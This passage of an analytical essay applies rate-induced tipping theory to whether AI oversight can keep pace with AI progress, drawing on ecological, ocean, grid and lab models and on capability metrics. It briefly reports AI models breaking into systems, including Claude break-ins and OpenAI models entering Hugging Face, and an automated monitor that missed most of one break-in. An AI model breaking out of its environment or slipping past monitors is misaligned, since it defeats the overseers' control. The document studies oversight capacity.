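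The table also gives the critical speed for a rise of a given size. A rise of 3.14 tips the system if it is faster than 2, and a rise of 5.5 if it is faster than 1.25. Even in this small example, then, the critical speed of AI progress depends on the size of the rise and the starting point.

During the burst at $r = 2$, the agency would see little wrong. Its oversight improves the whole time and is 1.14 units better at the point of no return than at the start. For the first half of the burst, it is still ahead of AI. If AI progress stops after 1.5 units of time, the gap is 0.87, and oversight draws level with AI about 1.3 units later. If it stops after 1.65, the gap is 1.17 and grows without limit within about the same time, even though AI is no longer improving. Slowing AI growth to 0.5 instead of stopping it would have to happen by 1.40, because the boundary at that speed is a gap of 0.71.

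### Ecosystems, an ocean current and a power grid

In the best-understood example, animals graze on plants. The animals eat more as plants become more plentiful, but only up to a point, because overgrown plants are poorer food and harder to graze. If the plants start growing faster, a larger herd can keep them at the same height, provided the herd has time to grow. If the growth rate rises too quickly, the plants become overgrown before the herd is large enough. The animals then eat less and breed less, so the plants grow even taller. *Tipping Phenomena and Points of No Return in Ecosystems* calls this a vicious cycle and simulates it by raising the plants' growth rate from 0.75 to 1.35 per day. The herd survives when the rate parameter, which sets how quickly the rise happens, is 0.1 and dies out when it is 0.2, so the critical value lies between the two. The basin-instability test had already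 shown that speed could matter for any rise that ends above about 1.08 per day.

Ritchie and colleagues examine a version of this model in which the animals' death rate also rises, and two other models. One represents the Atlantic overturning circulation, which carries warm water north and keeps western Europe mild. Fresh water from melting ice can shut it down. The other represents a small power grid with rising demand. In all three, the forcing rises by a fixed amount and stops short of any critical level.

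| Model | Rise in the forcing | Tracks at | Tips at | Critical rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plants and grazing animals | 51% of the way to the fold | 0.03 | 0.1 | about 0.0453 |
| Atlantic circulation | fresh water from 0 to 0.365 million cubic metres a second | 0.005 | 0.017 | about 0.01645 |
| Power grid | demand from 5 to 10, in the model's units | slow enough rises | 50, 130 and 400 | not given |

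The rates are not comparable between models. Each rate sets how fast the forcing rises along a fixed curve, so a critical rate holds only for a curve of that shape and height. In the ocean model, a rise only 3 per cent faster than the critical rate shuts the current down.

Ritchie and colleagues describe all three models as relatively simple and their results as qualitative. They also cite two studies, from 1997 and 2021, in which the Atlantic circulation collapses in fuller climate models if emissions or fresh water increase fast enough. Their real-world example is a near-blackout in England after a football semi-final in 1990. The grid's controllers had prepared for high demand, but the match went to extra time and penalties, and when it ended, demand rose too quickly for them to react. Ritchie and colleagues say only that this was "arguably" a rate effect. They are right to be careful,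 because the grid did not fail and nobody can rerun the evening with a slower rise to the same peak.

### Experiments with heated ducts

Engineers have made that comparison in the laboratory with a device called a Rijke tube, in which air flows through a duct past an electrically heated grid. The duct is quiet at low power, but above a certain power, heat and sound reinforce each other and produce a loud, steady tone. Just below that power, both the quiet state and the tone are stable, so a large enough disturbance can start the tone. Engineers study the effect because similar vibrations can damage rocket engines and gas turbines.

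Sreelatha, Radhakrishnan and Sujith report the cleanest result in *Shock-induced tipping in a thermoacoustic system* (2026). Their duct stays quiet up to about 2.26 volts if the voltage rises very slowly. When they raised it at 3 millivolts a second to 2.16 volts and held it there, the duct stayed quiet in all ten trials. When they jumped from 0.50 to 2.16 volts within 0.3 milliseconds, it began to oscillate loudly in all ten, and pressure fluctuations rose from 4 to 300 pascals. The final voltage was the same in both cases and below the critical level, which rules out a bifurcation. The quiet trials at that voltage also make background noise an unlikely cause.

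So speed alone can determine the outcome in a physical system. The experiment does not locate a critical speed, because the two speeds differ by a factor of almost two million.

An earlier experiment used more moderate speeds but addressed a slightly different question. In *Experimental investigation on preconditioned rate induced tipping in a thermoacoustic system* (2017), Tony, Subarna and colleagues first disturbed the air with loudspeakers, using a sound that would have died away at the starting power. They then switched the speakers off and raised the heater power from 86.5 to 93 per cent of its critical value in about a third of a second. The sound faded at first, then grew into the full tone. The review *Rijke tube* (2022) credits this line of work as the first on rate-induced tipping in such ducts.

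Tony and colleagues call the effect "preconditioned" because it needs an initial disturbance. Raising the power moves the boundary closer to the quiet state but does not move the quiet state itself, so a perfectly quiet duct would not tip. In their simplified equation, a disturbance of size 0.4 starts safely inside a boundary at 0.53, which then shrinks to 0.23. If the parameter rises at 0.003 per unit of time, the disturbance dies away before the boundary reaches it. At 0.02, the boundary reaches the disturbance before it can die away. The critical rate is about 0.013 for this disturbance and differs for others. An agency could lose control in the same way if AI capability rose quickly while the agency was still recovering from an otherwise harmless incident.

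Rapid change can also delay tipping. *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals* (2021) describes a heated duct in which the faster the voltage rose, the further it passed the critical level before the tone set in. *Experiments and modelling of rate-dependent transition delay in a stochastic subcritical bifurcation* (2018) found such a delay in a small combustor and calls it "rate-delayed" tipping. In these experiments the system crosses a threshold and takes time to respond, so a delay that depends on speed is not evidence that speed caused the tipping.

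### When falling behind counts as tipping

Mathematicians disagree about how to define rate-induced tipping, which matters for AI because AI capability may not level off soon. The usual definition, a failure of end-point tracking, applies only when the forcing settles at a final level. Hoyer-Leitzel and Nadeau show that simply extending this definition to forcing that never settles gives the wrong answer.

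Their first example is a system that chases an exponentially growing target:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -(x - e^{rt}).$$

In the long run, $x$ approaches $e^{rt}/(1+r)$. With $r = 0.5$ it stays at two-thirds of the target, so the distance between them grows without limit. By the extended definition, the system tips at every speed. But no speed causes an abrupt change, and all starting points lead to the same path. If oversight behaved like this, it would fall further behind AI every year in absolute terms, but it could always handle two-thirds of what AI could do. That might be dangerous, but a small extra push would never make oversight collapse.

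Their second example has almost the same form as the running example. At a growth speed of 0.75, oversight in the running example stays ahead of AI by 0.5 instead of 1, and it keeps that lead as long as growth continues. Oversight never returns to the equilibrium for constant capability, so the extended definition counts this as tipping too. The important change happens at a speed of 1, when the lead disappears.

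Hoyer-Leitzel and Nadeau propose to define tipping using the path that the system follows after a long time under the changing forcing, instead of an equilibrium. Tipping occurs when the forcing changes so fast that systems starting near this path stop converging to it. Other mathematicians have proved that the new definition agrees with the old one for a single state variable and a forcing that eventually settles. When Hoyer-Leitzel and Nadeau wrote, nobody had shown this for several variables.

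The new definition is more useful for AI because it applies whether or not growth stops. It also fits the earlier test of comparing two nearly identical agencies.

A smaller disagreement is over how to classify sudden jumps. Sreelatha and colleagues treat their result as a fourth type, shock-induced tipping, which they describe as the limit of rate-induced tipping as the speed becomes infinite. But their voltage stayed at its new level after the jump, and the same level did no harm when they approached it slowly. For prevention, then, it is a rate effect, because a slower rise would have avoided the tipping. Slowing the rise in AI capability would not help against a disaster that reduces oversight directly while capability stays the same. In the running example, a jump of 2 units in capability and a sudden loss of 2 units of oversight have the same effect on the gap, so the two cases look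 identical afterwards.

### Oversight that must keep up with variety

The model by Li and Lu, from November 2026, is the nearest thing to a rate condition for AI oversight. They measure an AI system's behavioural variety $V$ in bits, so that each doubling in the number of distinguishable behaviours adds one bit:

$$V = \log_2(1 + MS).$$

Here $M$ is the scope of the tasks given to the system, and $S$, between 0 and 1, is the share of that scope it can cover. Oversight has to be able to tell these behaviours apart. It gains $\rho u$ bits of coverage a year, where $u$ is the effort people put in and $\rho$ how productive that effort is, and it loses a share $\mu$ of its coverage each year through staff turnover and outdated standards. Oversight holds if

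$$\frac{\mu V + dV/dt}{\rho u} < 1.$$

The first term in the numerator measures the resources needed to cover the present variety, and the second measures those needed to keep up with its growth.

Suppose $\mu = 0.2$ a year and $\rho u = 3$ bits a year, values chosen only for illustration, and the number of behaviours rises from 16 to 1,024, or from 4 bits to 10. An AI system held at 10 bits is tolerable because the left side is $2/3$, which is below 1. If the rise takes eight years, variety grows by 0.75 bits a year and the left side climbs from 0.52 to 0.92, still below 1. If it takes two years, variety grows by 3 bits a year and the left side starts at 1.27, of which 0.27 comes from the level of variety and 1 from its growth.

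The condition describes where oversight is heading, not where it is, so it does not show by itself what happens next. Suppose coverage starts at 5 bits, one more than the AI system's variety. In the eight-year case, coverage grows faster than it needs to and stays ahead throughout, but in the two-year case variety overtakes it after about ten months. In Li and Lu's model, oversight then starts to erode, because a supervisory apparatus that cannot cover what it supervises loses its effect. If this erosion begins at once and removes a further 40 per cent of coverage a year, coverage settles at 5 bits, half of what is needed, and stays there after the AI system has stopped changing. The final level of AI is the same in both cases, so this is rate-induced tipping.

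If coverage has a head start and begins at 9 bits, it is still slightly ahead when the two-year rise ends, even though the left side of the condition was above 1 the whole time. Li and Lu prove that oversight can never fall behind by more than the difference between the greatest possible variety and its starting coverage, so an agency that starts with more than 10 bits is safe at any speed.

This limit exists because variety, $V$, cannot exceed $\log_2(1+M)$. As the AI system approaches full coverage of its tasks, the growth term shrinks to zero, so in the long run Li and Lu's condition depends only on the level. Speed matters only while capability is still growing or while developers keep raising the bound by widening the scope.

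Li and Lu's paper is conceptual, and they state that none of its claims has been verified on a real system and that nobody has calibrated its parameters on a real organisation. They also treat the productivity of oversight as constant, but acknowledge that AI auditors might raise it along with capability, in which case oversight might keep pace indefinitely. The closest they come to data is on the level of oversight, not its speed. In four large open-source software projects, changes had about 1.3 independent reviewers on average, while Li and Lu calculate that 8 to 13 would be needed to miss no more than 5 per cent of errors. The estimate of 8 to 13 is itself shaky, because it relies on detection rates from trials of peer review at medical journals.

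### What the argument from speed still needs

Writers on AI policy often argue, without equations, that institutions are too slow. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026), for example, warns of regulation that responds to a technology only once it is economically embedded or politically hard to reverse. This is closer to a claim about tipping than a complaint about slowness would be, because it includes a reason why late action might fail. But the technology could become just as entrenched under slow growth if regulators waited for harm before acting, and the cause would then be the waiting rather than the speed of growth.

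A more explicit version of the argument, circulated in 2023 shortly after GPT-4 appeared, was that the economy has an "adaptive limit", a maximum speed at which it can absorb new technology. Prices, contracts and careers take years to adjust, so the economy needs perhaps five to ten years to absorb an innovation on the scale of ChatGPT. GPT-4 followed ChatGPT within months. On this argument, growth beyond the limit brings no extra benefit and causes unemployment, crime and worse. The proposed remedy was to cap growth in the computing power used to train the largest models at 58 per cent a year, which would have delayed GPT-4 until 2029.

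Critics replied that the economy's adjustments to successive models overlap. A company that has not yet adopted the older model can go straight to the newer one, much as some countries adopted mobile phones without first building landlines. If so, the time between releases is weak evidence of whether the economy is keeping up.

Even if the estimate of five to ten years is right, it gives only a recovery rate $k$ of roughly 0.1 to 0.2 a year. The growth of AI gives some idea of the speed $v$, but nothing in the argument corresponds to the tipping radius $R$. Without such a radius, faster growth means a larger lag and more harm while the lag lasts, but the economy catches up once growth slows. Keeping change slow enough for the economy to stay near equilibrium throughout is a requirement for close tracking, which is much stricter than avoiding tipping. That requirement may still be good policy,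 since a few years of mass unemployment would be a disaster even if it was temporary.

To turn such an argument into a claim about rate-induced tipping, its supporters would have to identify a boundary beyond which catching up fails, and explain what creates it. They need a mechanism like the one in the example of the grazing animals, where falling behind reduces the ability to catch up. There are several plausible candidates for AI oversight. Inspectors may learn less from systems they no longer understand, as in the running example. Experienced staff may leave an agency that has lost its authority. AI companies that grow rich while regulators lag may use their wealth to keep the rules weak. These effects would have to outweigh the opposite reaction, in which a visible failure brings an agency more money and staff.

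The rise in capability also has to be large enough to carry the boundary past the old equilibrium, and faster than the critical speed. Whether it is that fast has to be measured. Testing whether a boundary exists is easier. Researchers could compare agencies whose industries adopted the same AI systems at different speeds and then stopped adding new ones. If the agencies that faced rapid adoption catch up within a few years, they were only lagging. If they keep losing ground after adoption has levelled off, while agencies that had more time oversee the same systems competently, that would be good evidence of a boundary.

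## Measuring how fast AI and institutions move

Several groups measure how fast AI improves and publish new figures every few months. The only data on how fast institutions move are dates scattered across laws, government orders and incident reports. In the running example, oversight fails when AI capability grows faster than oversight can improve, so the rate test requires both speeds in the same units.

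### Three measures of AI progress

Epoch AI, a research group, combines the results of many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scale is arbitrary, set by giving 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, and 150 to GPT-5, from August 2025. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Since then the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without such reasoning. The 14-point rate comes from a straight line fitted to 13 record-setting models. Recent scores are uncertain by about three points either way, which is nearly three months of progress at that rate.

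The evaluation group METR measures AI progress in human working time. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI models attempt the same tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's *time horizon* as the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. In the original data, for 2019 to 2025, the longest horizon doubled about every seven months. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November 2026. Drawing on that update, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra have reached horizons of about a working week, and that horizons now double every 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons grow about tenfold a year, up from threefold.

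A rough check supports the new figure. Claude 3 Opus could handle four-minute tasks in March 2024, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Going from four minutes to forty hours in 32 months requires doubling every three and a half months.

The third measure covers AI's part in building AI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and where its computing power goes. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how the company built the first of these. Anthropic drew about 15,000 research tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model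 rated how automated it was on a scale from 0 to 5. By August, Claude led about 26 per cent of the work, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It led or collaborated on more than 90 per cent, and did none of the work fully autonomously.

A steady rise in ability could produce the jump from 1 to 26 per cent in six months, even though it looks more abrupt than anything on the other two measures. Many tasks may have sat just below the line between "collaborates" and "leads" and crossed it at about the same time. The ratings also come from the company's own model.

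The rate test depends on how much faster research goes as a result. A METR study of November 2026 found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), though METR published it only in heavily redacted form. Anthropic had earlier estimated that doubling its pace of progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger than the one it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this. It takes the estimate to mean that researchers would have to work about forty times faster, and guesses that five times would be enough. Informed estimates of the required speedup therefore differ by a factor of eight, so converting productivity into pace of progress is mostly guesswork.

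### Is progress speeding up?

AI progress has sped up at least once. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI capability and checked how well each curve predicted later results. A pair of straight lines best described three of the measures, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth measure, a coding test that allows five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The other three mostly cover programming and mathematics, where developers can train models intensively because computers can check the answers. Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate because several accelerating curves fitted about equally well.

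AI progress may have accelerated a second time in 2026. The highest score on Epoch AI's index rose from 153 in mid-November 2025 to 174 a year later, a rise of 21 points instead of 14. Epoch AI had fitted its trend to models released up to June 2026, and extending that trend to November gives 168, with a 90 per cent prediction interval of 164 to 174. The latest record is at the top of that interval, which is weak evidence of an acceleration.

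Growth estimates from short windows have misled people before. In April 2026 Anthropic published its own version of the index for a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that the estimated growth rate depended on where one placed the break in the trend. Growth had risen from about 16 points a year to 29 with the break at one model, and to 67 with the break at the next. A rate of 67 would have added about 40 points between April and November, but the record on Epoch AI's index rose by about 15.

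AI progress might also keep accelerating by itself, because better AI speeds up AI research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculate that this could happen if each extra point on Epoch AI's index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They roughly estimate the gain at 9 per cent per point since coding agents appeared, and think it has been rising.

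Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a similar condition,

$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma} > 1,$$

where $a$ is how much a gain in AI's research ability raises research productivity, $\chi$ the share of this benefit that survives testing and reaches the next system, and $\sigma$ how quickly further progress gets harder. Above 1, each gain leads to a larger one. This can be hard to see at first, because every gain has to wait for the next system. If one development cycle lasts $\tau$, the extra progress cannot grow at a rate faster than $\ln\mathcal{R}/\tau$. With $\mathcal{R} = 1.5$ and six-month cycles, it doubles every ten months at best. Burtsev concludes that rapid growth is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of self-amplification. A steady 14 points a year therefore cannot rule it out, and a jump to 21 cannot establish it. Computing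 power gives no sign of a runaway either. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, more slowly than in 2023.

### A speed without a unit

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, raises a deeper problem with all of these speeds by arguing that no measure of AI capability has equal units. One degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature anywhere on the scale, whereas benchmarks can usually show that one model is better than another, but not by how much. If Lewis is right, whether AI appears to be accelerating depends partly on the scale used. Epoch AI's index has risen roughly linearly since 2024, while time horizons, measured in hours, have grown exponentially over the same period.

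Time horizons use a more familiar unit, the hour, but the same proportional increase can be much harder at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes the recent trend more impressive, because models moved past the 2-to-30-minute range some time after March 2024 and their horizons have kept doubling at least as fast since.

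The time horizons are less certain than their growth rate. METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that errors in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent in every variation tried. A factor of 2.3 is about four months of progress at the present pace.

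Changing the scale used to measure capability can change the size of the gap between AI and oversight, but not the delay between the date when AI first manages a task and the date when overseers can reliably check the result. In Hoyer-Leitzel and Nadeau's example of an exponentially growing target, the system that tracks the target falls further and further behind, but with $r = 0.5$ it always reaches each level $\ln(1.5)/0.5 \approx 0.8$ units of time after the target does. On a logarithmic scale, the distance between them is constant too. Anyone who reports a widening gap between AI and oversight should therefore say whether the delay in months is also growing.

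### How long institutions take

Delays are also the only thing we can measure from the record for institutions. The table gives one dated case for each of four levels and the rise in the highest score on Epoch AI's index. The index's main trend begins with GPT-4 in March 2023.

| Level | Case | Time taken | Rise in the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Anthropic finds a break-in by an early Claude Opus 4.6, January to August 2026 | 7 months | 7 points |
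| Emergency order | US export controls on two Anthropic models, 12 June to 1 July 2026 | 19 days | none |
| Statute | EU AI Act, proposal in April 2021 to the original date for most rules, August 2026 | 5 years 3 months | 36 points since March 2023 |
| Treaty process | UN talks on autonomous weapons, up to the decision of November 2026 to start drafting | 13 years | 48 points since March 2023 |

Laboratories can act within days once they know about a fault. Anthropic disclosed its first three break-ins nine days after OpenAI had disclosed a similar incident. *Anthropic стверджує, що Клод керує 26% її досліджень та розробок* (Сизов, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused some training after discovering that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Noticing a fault can take much longer, as the first row of the table shows. Repair can also be slow when the fault lies in a model's behaviour rather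 than its surroundings. EleutherAI read Anthropic's safety reports as showing that known misbehaviour halves in about four months, during which time horizons now roughly double.

The emergency order shows that a government can move faster than any AI trend. On 12 June the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, so if that was one of the two, the government acted within three days of its release. But the order did not make anyone better at inspecting AI, so in the running example it briefly lowered capability $c$ without raising $h$, the capability that oversight can handle.

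Legislation acts on $h$, but slowly. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no specific rules for general-purpose models such as the one behind ChatGPT, which was released in November 2022. Legislators added such rules during negotiations, and the Act entered into force in August 2024. The Commission's power to fine developers of these models was due to start in August 2026, three years and eight months after ChatGPT's release. In November 2025 the Commission also proposed delaying the rules for most high-risk uses of AI until December 2027, more than six and a half years after the original proposal. Between August 2024 and August 2026, the highest score on Epoch AI's index rose from 130 to 162.

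Treaties are slower still. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), from The Science Diplomat, reports that experts now have two years to write a text and governments have not decided whether it will be binding. If AI time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow a hundredfold in those two years.

The typical delay is probably longer than in these cases, because they include only problems that somebody eventually acted on and leave out those that institutions have noticed but not yet dealt with. The starting dates are also debatable, since worry about a technology begins before anyone proposes a law. Most importantly, we can't calculate an institution's speed of adaptation from the delay alone. We would also have to know how much more capable a system the institution could oversee afterwards, and nobody has measured that for any row of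 the table.

Scholars call the mismatch between technology and law the *pacing problem*. *The Moral Check* (Amin, Zinaida and Mohamad Ali, 2026) traces it to work from 1980 and 2011, including David Collingridge's dilemma, which is that people can easily steer a technology before they can foresee its effects, but find it hard to change course once those effects are visible. The paper draws AI capability as an exponential curve and institutional oversight as a straight line, without data for either. Any exponential curve eventually overtakes any straight line, so the conclusion follows from the choice of shapes. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* likewise describes governance and evaluation methods as "struggling to match the pace" of AI, which is probably true but doesn't quantify the shortfall.

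### A century in a decade, or a normal technology

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect the mismatch to get much worse. Once AI can meaningfully substitute for human researchers, they argue, the world could see a century of technological progress in a decade. They think this would happen even if computing power stopped growing and AI did not speed up its own improvement, because so many AI systems could be doing research. New weapons, AI-enabled autocracy and other problems would then require hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession.

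If technology moves ten times faster and lawmakers do not, the five years and three months of the AI Act would cover as much technological change as 52 years do at the old pace. Even the 19-day emergency order would cover six months of change at that pace.

This argument depends on AI being able to replace researchers, and the evidence on that is mixed. Anthropic's 26 per cent and METR's factor of two point towards it, but when METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, in the same update, its staff judged none of the designs useful. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) suggest two signs that should make planners reconsider long timelines: AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Neither has clearly happened yet, but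 a one-week horizon and a 26 per cent share are both within a doubling or two of these thresholds. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues add that annual assessments would be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue instead, in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, that adoption limits the overall pace. They separate inventing a method, building products with it, and adopting those products. Factories needed decades to benefit from electric motors because owners first had to redesign buildings and work routines. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades too, especially where mistakes are dangerous, which would give institutions time to adapt. Kapoor's comments on METR's November 2026 update were consistent with this view. Newsroom America reported that he welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models did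 badly on open-ended work.

This view has some support from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, cited by Sarma and colleagues, in which the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Part of that 69-year difference comes from how the questions were worded, and the survey predates reasoning models. The view also has some historical support. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, finds that societies eventually absorbed every earlier technological upheaval, and proposes testing whether law, education and labour markets adapt to this one within years or are overwhelmed within months. The AI Act took years, but whether that counts as adapting depends on what happens to AI in the meantime.

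I think the two sides disagree more about where speed matters than about how fast things are moving. Slow adoption limits how widely people use AI, but not how capable it becomes. Narayanan and Kapoor may well be right that an agency overseeing AI in hospitals has time. But AI companies are the first to adopt their own systems, and at Anthropic the share of research led by AI rose from less than 1 per cent to 26 per cent in half a year. Slow adoption elsewhere therefore gives little protection against a loss of control inside an AI company.

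### Whether AI can speed up oversight

Both positions mostly assume that institutions move at human speed. If AI can do the inspecting, oversight may speed up along with the systems being inspected, as nearly every process does in EleutherAI's model.

Anthropic reports that more than 30,000 AI agents worked at the company at the same time in August 2026. An automated monitor checked over a billion of their decisions that month before they took effect and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 20,000. No human team could read a billion decisions, so this check already runs at machine speed. According to IT之家, a second system reviews finished work, flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for closer inspection, and passes about 50 of them to human reviewers.

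The last step, human review, does not grow with the agents' work. People see one flagged transcript in 2,000. If the agents' work grows tenfold and reviewers still read 50 transcripts, they will see one in 20,000. This may be harmless if the automated system picks the right 50. But the monitor that Anthropic tested on the Mythos 5 break-in missed nearly all of it, so the system may not pick the right ones.

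METR's results suggest that AI helps oversight less than it helps development. Writing code is easy to check, and AI has improved at it quickly. Designing a good evaluation takes judgement, and METR's staff found nothing useful for that task. If this difference persists, every advance in AI raises the growth speed $r$ by more than it raises the top adaptation speed $s$. But the difference could shrink. Claude's score rose from 51 to 64 per cent between November 2025 and April 2026 in Anthropic's tests of whether it could choose a better next step in a research project than a human researcher. The Decoder quotes Anthropic as wanting the option to slow AI development so that alignment research can "keep up", which suggests that the company does not expect automated oversight alone to close the gap.

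### Why a growing gap is not yet tipping

Even if someone measured the gap between AI and oversight and found that it had widened for several years, that would not show whether the system was tipping. In the running example with $s = 1$, suppose two agencies both start at rest with a gap of −1, and AI capability grows at 0.98 for one and 1.02 for the other.

| Time | Gap at $r = 0.98$ | Gap at $r = 1.02$ |
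|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | −0.51 | −0.49 |
| 5 | −0.20 | −0.12 |
| 10 | −0.15 | 0.00 |
| 20 | −0.14 | +0.81 |

For the first five units of time, both agencies lose most of their lead over AI, and their records look nearly the same. The first agency then settles at a small lead and keeps it as long as growth continues. The second loses control shortly after time 20. A 4 per cent difference in the speed of AI causes these different outcomes, but even METR's doubling time, the most robust measure of that speed, can shift by several per cent depending on the method of analysis.

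I chose these numbers to be close to the critical speed. If AI were moving at five times that speed, or at a fifth of it, crude measurements would be good enough. Nobody knows which of these cases we are in, because every published figure measures $r$ or a delay. To tell whether 14 points a year is fast or slow, we would also need $s$, the fastest that oversight can improve, and the gap at which oversight stops recovering.

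Researchers could start by measuring oversight the way METR measures AI. They could give inspectors finished work by AI systems, some with planted faults, and find the task length at which inspectors catch half of the faults in a fixed time. Repeating this every few months, with whatever AI tools the inspectors use by then, would give a doubling time for oversight to compare with AI's 3.6 months. That doubling time would reflect oversight's present speed. To estimate its top speed, researchers would have to compare agencies with different budgets and different distances behind AI. They could learn how far behind an agency can fall and still recover only from agencies that had already fallen too far.

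## When several routes act together

In the running example, all three safety margins depend on the same quantity, $s - r$, the amount by which the top adaptation speed of oversight exceeds the growth speed of AI. The margin for speed is $s - r$ itself. The smallest fatal shock is $2\sqrt{s-r}$. Under a stream of small disturbances of size $\sigma$, Kramers' formula gives a mean escape time of

$$\mathbb{E}[\tau] \approx \frac{\pi}{\sqrt{s-r}}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{8\,(s-r)^{3/2}}{3\sigma^2}\right).$$

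Faster AI growth therefore makes an agency easier to knock over, even when the growth is well below the critical rate. With $s = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.6$, the margins are:

| Growth speed $r$ | Room below the critical rate | Smallest fatal shock | Mean escape time | Chance of escape within 100 units of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | about 5,200 | 2% |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.73 | about 450 | 20% |
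| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.41 | about 61 | 81% |

(The formula gets less accurate as the barrier gets lower. An exact calculation for the last row gives about 70.)

When AI grows at half the critical rate, the fatal shock is 29 per cent smaller than with no growth, but the escape time is 99 per cent shorter, or about 1/85 as long. An analyst who checked only that AI was growing more slowly than the critical rate would call this agency safe, but ordinary disturbances would probably make it lose control within 100 units of time.

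A slow loss of skill does the same damage. If $s$ falls from 1 to 0.5 while AI capability stays constant, the last row of the table applies again.

Slower growth also leaves more time for something to go wrong, because the same rise in capability takes longer. Suppose capability has to rise by 10 units. At a speed of 0.5 this takes 20 units of time, and the chance of losing control on the way is about 28 per cent. At 0.25 it takes twice as long, but the chance falls to 9 per cent. The chance is lowest, about 5 per cent, at a speed near 0.1. Slowing down further raises it slightly, but this matters only if the disturbances stop once AI reaches its final level, which seems unlikely.

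### Noise and speed in published models

The closest published calculation to this one is in *Rate and Noise-Induced Tipping Working in Concert* (Slyman and Jones, 2022), which uses the running example's equation with $s = 1$. The forcing rises by 3 units along an S-shaped curve and then levels off. Without noise, the system tips once the rate parameter reaches $4/3$. At a rate parameter of 1, the forcing's growth rate peaks at 2.25, more than twice the top adaptation speed, but the peak is too brief to tip the system by itself. When Slyman and Jones added noise of size 0.15, 193 of 3,000 simulated runs tipped within 30 units of time. With constant forcing, noise of that size would take more than $10^{51}$ units of time on average to tip the system.

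They also calculated how much push from noise it takes to tip the system. On their scale, the amount is 5.33 when noise acts alone. It falls to 0.68 at a rate parameter of 0.5, which is well under half the critical value, and to only 0.05 at a rate parameter of 1. On the most likely path to tipping, the gap reaches zero exactly halfway through the rise.

One of their comparisons is misleading. They compare an expected tipping time of about 10 units with the rise to one of more than $10^{12}$ without it, but the first figure averages only the runs that tipped during the simulation. The other 94 per cent did not tip during the rise, and their expected tipping time afterwards was as long as before. For a burst of growth, the chance of tipping during the burst is a better measure than the mean escape time.

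Ritchie and Sieber (2016), in *Probability of noise and rate-induced tipping*, found that close to the critical rate, tipping depends on both noise and rate only when the noise is of intermediate strength. Very weak noise almost never tips the system, and strong noise can tip it at any time, including long before or after the growth spurt. They also warn that Kramers' formula fails at the peak of a burst that comes close to the critical rate, so the table above applies only to steady growth. Their approximation gives a lower critical speed for larger rises. For an S-shaped rise of size $\Delta$ in the running example, the approximate critical peak speed is $\Delta/(\Delta - 2)$, which is 3 for a rise of 3 but only 1.25 for a rise of 10.

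Temporary losses of control behave similarly. Deeley, Ashwin and Feudel (2026) studied a model nerve cell in *Quantifying combined rate- and noise-induced transitions in a multiscale system*. The model has only one stable state but can make long excursions away from it. Even when the input changed too slowly to cause an excursion by itself, the change made noise exponentially more likely to cause one, because it moved the state and the threshold closer together. Noise could also prevent an excursion that the changing input would otherwise have caused.

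The most realistic of these models represents the Atlantic overturning circulation and allows all three types of tipping. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Anticipating AMOC transitions via deep learning*, ran it with fresh water, in millions of cubic metres a second, rising at different speeds:

| | Rise over 10,000 years | Rise over 200 years |
|---|---|---|
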